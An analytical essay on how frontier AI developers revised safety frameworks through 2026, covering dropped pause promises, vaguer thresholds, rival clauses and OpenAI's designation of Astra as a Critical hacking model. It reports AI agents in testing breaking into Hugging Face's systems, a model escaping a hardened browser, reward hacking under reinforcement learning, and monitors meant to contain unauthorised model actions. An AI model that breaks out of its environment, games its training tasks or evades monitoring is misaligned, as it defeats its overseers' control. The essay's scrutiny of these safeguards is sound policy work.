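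This reason is partly convincing, because a model might become dangerous in biology long before it can automate research. But it does not explain why Anthropic could not set separate warning tests for each threshold. In October 2024, the company had given a different reason for avoiding fixed tests. It wrote that they could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed often. That is a fair point about the science, but avoiding fixed tests gives up one benefit of the original promise. When Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4, readers could not check the claim against a list of tests written before the model existed.

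Anthropic disclosed the withdrawal explicitly in the changelog, but its website entry for the same day mentioned only the new promise to reconsider the thresholds. That entry described version 2.1 as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds would require more than ASL-3. A journalist writing for Obsolete, who was looking for this kind of change, relied on the website entry and missed the fuller explanation. Obsolete later amended the article to say that a redline linked from the website discussed the change.

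### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Other developers have changed their wording with less explanation. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces individual commitments through successive versions of AI safety frameworks and compares the changes with each developer's account of them. AI models did much of the classification and no other person checked it independently, so Zhu's judgements about whether a change weakened a commitment should be treated with some caution. The quotations are more reliable because Zhu checked them against stored copies of the documents.

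Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, and the comparison is with "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but Zhu found that the announcement did not reveal the direction of this change.

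Removing "2x" may matter less than it seems, because "e.g." made the figure only an example. The change of baseline makes the threshold harder to apply, because the new phrase could make it stricter or looser depending on which years the company chooses. Suppose that AI progressed by 10 points a year on some index from 2020 to 2024 and by 15 points in 2025, and that a new model raises the rate to 20. The rate has doubled compared with 2020–2024 but has risen by only a third compared with 2025. If "historical" also includes slower years before 2020, the rate has more than doubled.

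The removal of "can" is more important. Under version 2.0, a model that could greatly accelerate research would reach the threshold even if nobody had used it that way yet. Version 3.0, read literally, requires the acceleration to have happened. Google DeepMind could defend the change as more accurate, because actual progress is easier to observe than potential progress, and its framework also has alert thresholds meant to give earlier warning. But if a model reaches the threshold only after it has accelerated research, there is less time to add safeguards.

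The new wording is vaguer about the baseline and easier to stay below. To show that it is also more accurate, Google DeepMind could publish the years it uses as its baseline and apply both versions to the same model. If both produced the same result at the same time, the change would have had little practical effect. Anthropic's 2025 policy shows that a developer can be more specific. For its highest research threshold, the policy used early 2018 to early 2024 as the baseline and estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year on average. Anthropic later revised this threshold too.

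xAI, the developer of the Grok models, removed a number that had served as an actual limit. In December 2025 its framework required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie under pressure. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI instead promises to apply acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies, with "a margin of security", and to determine whether the risks are "acceptable". Zhu found no published explanation from xAI of this or any other change in that revision.

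The old limit was generous, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed, and it covered only one kind of behaviour. The new text covers every risk that xAI identifies, as well as the overall risk, so the company could be applying a stricter standard. Outsiders could have compared a score with the old limit, but they cannot check whether xAI has correctly judged a risk to be acceptable.

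*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate, and none reached 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues also warn that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate revision from a weaker commitment unless the developer publishes a list of changes with reasons.

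The xAI change made the wording vaguer. It may also have made the standard easier to meet, but judging that requires evidence that xAI could provide, such as its current criteria for dishonesty and its models' MASK scores around the time of the revision. If a new model had scored just above 50%, removing the limit would have allowed its release. If xAI's models were scoring 10%, the old limit barely constrained them, and the obvious improvement would have been to lower it.

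### Models and files that fall out of view

A developer can also keep a threshold unchanged but test fewer models against it. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2025, requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches the High level. Under a footnote, as Zhu summarises it, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from a model below that level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI's list of twelve changes from the previous version does not mention this, and Zhu treats it as an undisclosed weakening.

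The footnote makes sense for some of these models. Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run. This is unlikely to give it new abilities. Distilling a model means training another model, often a smaller one, to imitate it. Repeating every test on each compressed copy of a model that has already passed would waste time.

Fine-tuning is different because it trains the model further on new data, which may add skills. A general model might be just below the High level in biology, while a version trained on specialist virology papers might be above it. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for this by requiring its tests to leave some margin, in case somebody modified the model with one of the company's fine-tuning products. If OpenAI's exemption also applies to models made from other exempt models, small gains could add up without triggering a new assessment,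 much as the NRC's method for Davis-Besse could have approved one short delay after another.

OpenAI could settle much of this by testing a sample of fine-tuned models in the areas its framework covers. If none came close to High, the footnote would be an accurate shortcut. If some crossed it, the exemption would be too broad, at least for fine-tuning. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, so it would also help to know how often OpenAI has made them and why.

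Meta's change was harder to spot because the company kept the same version label when it replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a text narrower in scope in March 2025. Later citations that give only the label could refer to either text.

A narrower scope is easier to comply with. It would also be more accurate if the models or risks Meta left out could not plausibly lead to the catastrophic outcomes the framework is meant to prevent. To judge that, readers would need both copies of the framework and a list of what only the first one covered. Meta kept the old label, so readers had no sign that the framework had changed.

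Zhu found nine cases in which developers had replaced a framework file at the same web address or under the same version label, and judged two of the changes material. Zhu kept each file with its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. If developers published the date and hash of every file beside its version label, readers could tell that a document had changed, though not how or why.

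## Changing what an AI company must do once a threshold is crossed

A developer can keep a threshold unchanged but promise to do less when a model crosses it, much as the plant's operator might replace a shutdown with a management review.

Anthropic made the best-known change of this kind. In 2023 it promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a smaller set of firm commitments, a list of goals and regular reports on risk. It argued mainly that a pause achieves little if rivals carry on.

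### Three versions of Anthropic's promise

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this promise in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. GovAI found one exception that depended on other developers. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

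Version 2.0, in October 2024, made a pause one of the last resorts. If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures. These had to give the same level of assurance but could be quicker or simpler. For example, if Anthropic had not finished a filter for questions about biological weapons, it would have had to delay the model's release under version 1.0, but under version 2.0 it could release the model with every answer on advanced virology blocked. If no interim measure was good enough, the company had to impose stronger restrictions, such as withdrawing the model. It also had to pause training equally capable models until its security was sufficient.

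The change was reasonable, because a crude safeguard can protect the public just as well as a refined one. But it left two people inside the company to judge whether the substitute safeguard was equivalent.

The same version widened the exception based on rivals' actions. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

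Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals affect the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling, delay deployment or both | Anthropic may loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Interim measures first, then stronger restrictions, including a pause in training | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
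| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |

### What version 3.0 requires

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its firm commitments include the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. They also cover sabotage by models with access to sensitive systems, which could interfere with the training of their successors. Anthropic promises to describe these models' capabilities and how it monitors them. Once a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals on its own list.

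The more demanding measures are now recommendations to the industry. They include security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing model weights, and a "strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. GovAI points out that the old policy had presented some of them as Anthropic's own obligations.

Because of the condition about a lead, Anthropic starts with looser safeguards under version 3.0 and needs a reason to tighten them, whereas under version 2.0 it needed a reason to loosen strict ones. As with the launch of Challenger, this change matters most when the evidence is unclear, because whoever wants stricter protection now has to make the case.

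Two new publications are meant to make up for the lost promise. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". Some would be easier to check than others. Anthropic can meet its goal of launching "moonshot" security research just by starting a project. It also aims to build a testing method that finds more than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme do, and outsiders could check whether it had succeeded if Anthropic published the results.

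The second publication is a Risk Report, which Anthropic releases every three to six months. It describes what the models can do, the safeguards in place and why Anthropic decided to proceed. It also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly more risk than the public ones. If the decision to proceed depends partly on how little Anthropic adds to the risk from its competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the report.

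According to GovAI, Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if it has redacted the report significantly and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. Otherwise Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

Version 3.0 also replaced Anthropic's two thresholds for automated research with one, close to the higher of the two. At the lower threshold, the automation of an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic had promised to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It no longer promises to do this.

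### Anthropic's reasons

The first of Anthropic's three reasons for restructuring the policy was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

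The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but they had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The third was that some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which describes its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

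The third reason supports changing the security requirements, but it does not by itself justify dropping the promise to pause, because a company can stop training a model even if nobody knows how to protect it. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends on what happens when one company stops and the others continue.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made that argument in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Anthropic was concerned that it would fall behind, that less responsible developers would take the lead, and that it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

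Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise. He argues that a company knows too little to choose binding rules years in advance and may regret the ones it picks. He also thinks that without broad political support for slowing AI down, asking for too much can do harm.

Anthropic also argues that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold may force the company to stop, it has a reason not to declare it. This is a real problem, similar to the operator's temptation to blame a faulty sensor. Softening the consequence reduces the temptation but also defeats much of the threshold's purpose. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that broader outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations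 exist to do it. GovAI responds that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

GovAI came to view the policy more favourably as its researchers studied it. In their view, Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, keep the promise but use the exception for rivals, or drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option because the second would tempt Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

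However, Anthropic had options between these. GovAI itself suggested setting a minimum level of spending on safety goals and requiring the board to approve very capable models. Anthropic could also have promised a pause of fixed length, which would have hurt the company far less than one with no end date.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, liked the emphasis on open reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually over a series of reports without any single report causing alarm. A threshold that halts development, by contrast, gives everyone a clear moment to react.

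### How binding the promise was

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. He still considers the promise broken, because people had relied on it. In one exchange he cites, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

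GovAI was less troubled, partly because its researchers had never thought a pause likely, and partly because version 2.0 already had an exception for when another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards. But Anthropic named no developer that had done so when it announced version 3.0. It replaced the rule instead of using the exception, and Mowshowitz objects that the company is now willing to cross a threshold first.

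Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, conceded part of the criticism. He wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments, and that this showed poor judgement. People who had listened to Anthropic's staff therefore saw a larger change than those who had studied the exceptions.

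Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version. Anthropic's announcement did little to help readers notice this change. It explained the new structure at length without using the word "pause".

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic was in a dispute with the US military the week it published version 3.0. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company an ultimatum to lift its restrictions on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and it denies any link between the dispute and the policy change.

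The timing alone is weak evidence that the Pentagon dispute and the policy change were linked. The dispute was about what a customer may do with Claude, while the policy covers what Anthropic must do before it trains or releases a dangerous model, so giving up the promise to pause would not have met the Pentagon's demand. Anthropic also refused that demand, which counts against the idea that it was giving way to the military that week.

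Thomas's account of the drafting is better evidence. He wrote that staff had widely discussed something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and that many of them had had access to near-final drafts for at least three months. If he is right, the ultimatum cannot have prompted the change. The ultimatum could still have affected when Anthropic finished or published the new version, since Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently". Dated drafts and the board's minutes would show whether the promise to pause had already been removed before the dispute began.

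### Rival clauses and Meta's new consequence

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

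Google DeepMind's framework has a provision on marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds to what other models already make possible. Considering marginal risk can make sense. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives full instructions for a weapon, refusing to give those instructions protects few people. But calculating marginal risk requires knowing what attackers would otherwise have done, and each developer can cite its rivals' models to argue that its own adds little.

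Meta changed its required response more directly in April 2026, replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". Under the old framework, Meta had to withhold a model at the High level and work to reduce its risk to Moderate before releasing it. A model whose safeguards achieved this could therefore be released under either rule. If the safeguards helped but left the risk above Moderate, the old rule would have prevented release, whereas "Deploy with mitigations" does not by itself limit how much risk may remain.

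Meta could have a good reason for this. It has published the weights of many of its models, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. If a model runs only on Meta's servers, the company can filter requests and watch for misuse, so a ban on release is harder to justify. But Meta could have treated the two kinds of release separately and kept the ban for models that people can download.

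### Two companies and a pause

An example shows when Kaplan's argument holds. Suppose two companies have each trained a model that crosses a safety threshold, and neither has its safeguards ready. Each can release its model now or pause until its safeguards are ready. Each earns $8 billion if both pause and $10 billion if both release. If only one releases, it takes most of the customers and earns $15 billion, while the other earns $3 billion.

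Each unguarded model also adds a 4% chance of a disaster that would cost A and B $100 billion each and the public $1,000 billion. The expected cost of each unguarded model is therefore $4 billion for A, $4 billion for B and $40 billion for the public.

| Billions of dollars | A's result | B's result | Expected cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only A pauses | 3 − 4 = −1 | 15 − 4 = 11 | 40 |
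| Only B pauses | 15 − 4 = 11 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 40 |
| Both release | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 80 |

Whatever B does, A is $3 billion better off if it releases. A gets $11 billion instead of $8 billion if B pauses, and $2 billion instead of a $1 billion loss if B releases. B faces the same choice, so both release and end up with $2 billion each, when they would have had $8 billion each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

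If A pauses alone, A is worse off, but the public's expected cost falls from $80 billion to $40 billion. Kaplan's claim that stopping would help nobody needs a further assumption. For example, an attacker might need only one unguarded model, so that the chance of disaster is 4% whether one company releases or both do. A's pause would then make no difference to the public.

This assumption is plausible for weapons, because an attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. It is less plausible for accidents in which a company loses control of its own model, because each additional model is another chance for something to go wrong. Yet Anthropic's firm commitments in version 3.0 are strongest for chemical and biological weapons and weakest for automated research. To defend that arrangement, Anthropic has to rely on its other argument, that falling behind would leave less careful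 companies in charge. This argument is hard to test, because it depends on how much a frontier company influences its rivals.

The condition about a lead also makes sense in the example. Suppose A can finish its safeguards before B has a comparable model. If A releases immediately, it earns $15 billion and bears $4 billion of risk, leaving $11 billion. If waiting costs it $3 billion in sales, it earns $12 billion with no added risk, so it should wait. The condition therefore requires a company to wait when waiting costs it little in sales, but not when competition is fiercest, because in a close race neither company has a lead.

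### How standards can fall in steps

Rival clauses can weaken safeguards even if each company follows its own rule. Suppose that A and B each let through 5 in every 100 dangerous requests, and that each may loosen its safeguards as long as it lets through at most 1 more per 100 than its rival. A moves to 6, then B to 7, then A to 8. After ten moves in total, B lets through 15, three times as many as at the start.

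OpenAI's condition would prevent this spiral, because if both companies must stay stricter than any rival they cite, neither can undercut the other. But a careless third company could still lead both to loosen their safeguards. If it lets through 30, A and B could each move to 29, provided they met the other conditions. The main remaining limit would then be the requirement that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether that requirement is met.

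Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also has a clause that could lead the company to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can adopt them at a similar cost. If B found a cheap way to let through only 2 dangerous requests, A would have to try to match it.

### What a shared rule changes

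Suppose a law requires both companies to pause and fines any company that releases early. A company gains $3 billion by releasing early, so if the regulator catches every early release, a fine of more than $3 billion makes pausing the better choice whatever the other company does. If the regulator catches only one early release in four, the fine has to exceed $12 billion, because a company that releases early will pay, on average, only a quarter of it.

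The companies might also manage without a regulator by each promising to pause for as long as the other does. If A notices B breaking the agreement and immediately ends its own pause, B ends up with $2 billion instead of $11 billion and would have done better if it had kept its promise. This works only if A finds out before B has won over the customers.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They also proposed a series of capability thresholds that developers should pass only after showing they had sufficient safeguards. They wanted the test for the first threshold to focus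 on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. A shared threshold would protect the more careful company from that disadvantage. But their essay gives no figure for any threshold and does not settle who would enforce one. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

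OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

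Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He explained that loss reflects only the first stage of training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the essay, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability.

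| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push developers to use more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores. He preferred a mix of measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring.

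These figures are a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI had proposed using the limit with other evaluations. Verification is a harder problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and that Pachocki accepts that values are hard to compare between companies. In the example, A would not know whether B had exceeded the limit.

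In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, but thought some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.

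*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's essay, set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Pacing would let the authorities block the training or use of a model that passed certain capability levels without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

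This is closer to the regulator in the example than OpenAI's proposal is, because a company that wanted to break the rule could lose the chance to release at all. It also answers GovAI's criticism from the spring that a company should push harder for regulation if it blames a collective action problem for weakening its promises. InfoCom reports that Amodei thinks even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. In February, Anthropic had used similar reasoning to justify weakening its own commitments.

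Under Amodei's plan, someone must still choose the capability levels and decide when a model has reached them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He also writes that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An American law would not bind a Chinese developer, so Amodei proposes keeping China behind by restricting its access to chips and data centres, which would give American companies enough of a lead to wait.

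Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, though it wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

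The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. It still argues that the delay is real, because the company also mentioned it in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

If so, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026 without a shared rule. The example allows for this if the pause is short. Suppose A pauses briefly while B carries on, and this leaves A with $7 billion of sales instead of $3 billion. After its share of the risk, A has $3 billion, compared with $2 billion if both release. Competition is therefore a better argument against promising to pause for as long as it takes than against promising to pause for six weeks. A six-week pause is also only a modest test of the condition Mowshowitz set in the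 spring, when he said he would admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period at an important cost.

Some politicians want to go much further than either company. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*, 2026). Stanton expects legislation to become more likely when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

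## Deciding whether an AI threshold has been reached

A developer can keep a threshold and its promised response unchanged and still avoid acting, if it never finds that a model has reached the threshold. AI developers have wide discretion over this finding because they usually decide for themselves whether a model has reached the threshold.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each declared that it had reached one of its own AI thresholds. OpenAI announced in September that its model GPT-6 Astra had the most dangerous level of hacking ability defined in its framework. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either declaration came on time, because OpenAI had announced a rewrite of its rule two weeks before its declaration and Anthropic had changed its rule earlier in the year.

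### Reading an uncertain test

Suppose a developer will treat a model as dangerous if it can break into at least 70% of well-protected programs. It tries the model on 20 programs, and the model breaks into 12, or 60%. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The developer could continue under a rule that requires it to stop only after showing that the rate is above 70%, but not under a stricter rule that requires it to stop unless it can show that the rate is below 70%. If it tested 200 programs and the model broke into 120, the range would shrink to between 53% and 67%, and the developer could continue under either rule.

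A finding that a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability triggers safeguards only under the stricter rule, which treats a threshold as reached unless the company can rule the ability out. Anthropic followed such a rule when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Companies can be this cautious more easily when the rule requires an extra filter than when it requires a halt.

Test results can be wrong in ways that bigger samples don't fix. Attackers may get better results from a model than the testers did, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may also score above its real ability because it saw the test answers in training.

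### OpenAI's Critical level for hacking

The framework sets two levels of hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

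For some tests, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a level. But the determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leadership reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

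If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". That condition alone would let work resume as soon as OpenAI had written the standards down, but another part of its framework also requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development.

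OpenAI had not written safeguard standards for the Critical capability level when it published its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The appendices illustrate safeguards for the High level only, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking exercise broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was dealing with the break-in when Astra's test results arrived, so it is hard to separate the effects of the break-in from those of the results.

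On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

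OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. It also promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework.

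OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test's problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by outside or in-house experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

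The two unreported flaws are strong evidence because the model could not have memorised them. The results fit the threshold's wording less exactly. One browser and one operating system are hardly "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not publish a score that it had set in advance as the mark of Critical ability. It seems to have chosen the more cautious interpretation.

OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but, at first, to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced hacking work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

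### Whether OpenAI followed its rule

| Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's account of 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | It announced a revision on 18 August and designated Astra on 1 September under the 2025 definition |
| Halt development until Critical standards exist | It paused some Astra work from 7 August, some training for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August |
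| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | It isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitored Astra whenever it used tools |
| Give the reasoning behind a release | It published test results and a description of the safeguards before the release |

OpenAI can argue that it followed the halt rule. It did not determine that Astra was Critical until 1 September, and by then it had new security requirements. When OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the framework calls for additional safeguards and does not mention a halt.

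The counterargument is that a model's capabilities make it dangerous, whether or not the company has completed its formal process. If Astra was already at Critical on 7 August, the rule required OpenAI to stop all development of it until Critical standards existed, but OpenAI stopped only part of the work. By 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. Those may count as the missing standards, since the halt rule requires only that OpenAI specify them. But OpenAI did not publish them in the detail that the appendices give for High. *Path to Astra* describes two aims, stopping malicious users and containing unauthorised actions by the model, but does not state how much of either risk may remain.

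OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It therefore never publicly had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, the only situation in which the halt would have had any practical effect. OpenAI may have reached both conclusions honestly after several weeks of testing. But a company that wanted to avoid the halt would also have waited until its safeguards were ready before designating the model Critical.

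Three dates would help distinguish these explanations: when Astra first passed OpenAI's preset scores, when the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and when OpenAI approved its Critical standards. The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, so OpenAI should have a record of at least the second date.

The two-week training pause is weak evidence that the threshold worked. In September OpenAI linked the pause to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI might have paused the training even if Astra had been poor at hacking. The effects OpenAI tied to its 7 August finding were smaller. It added monitoring and paused the Astra work that did not meet the new controls.

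Whether the safeguards were sufficient was also a matter of judgement, because the framework does not set a maximum success rate for attacks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker making five independent attempts would succeed at least once 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵). The real figure should be lower, because OpenAI also filters requests and monitors accounts.

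### A second Critical model and the promised rewrite

In October OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* reports that the model costs half as much as its predecessor and keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra. OpenAI gave entering invoices into accounting software as an example of its use.

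Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model may go on general release once its safeguards are sufficient. The public can therefore infer little from the label "Critical" about how widely OpenAI will distribute a model. Release depends entirely on the safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are sufficient.

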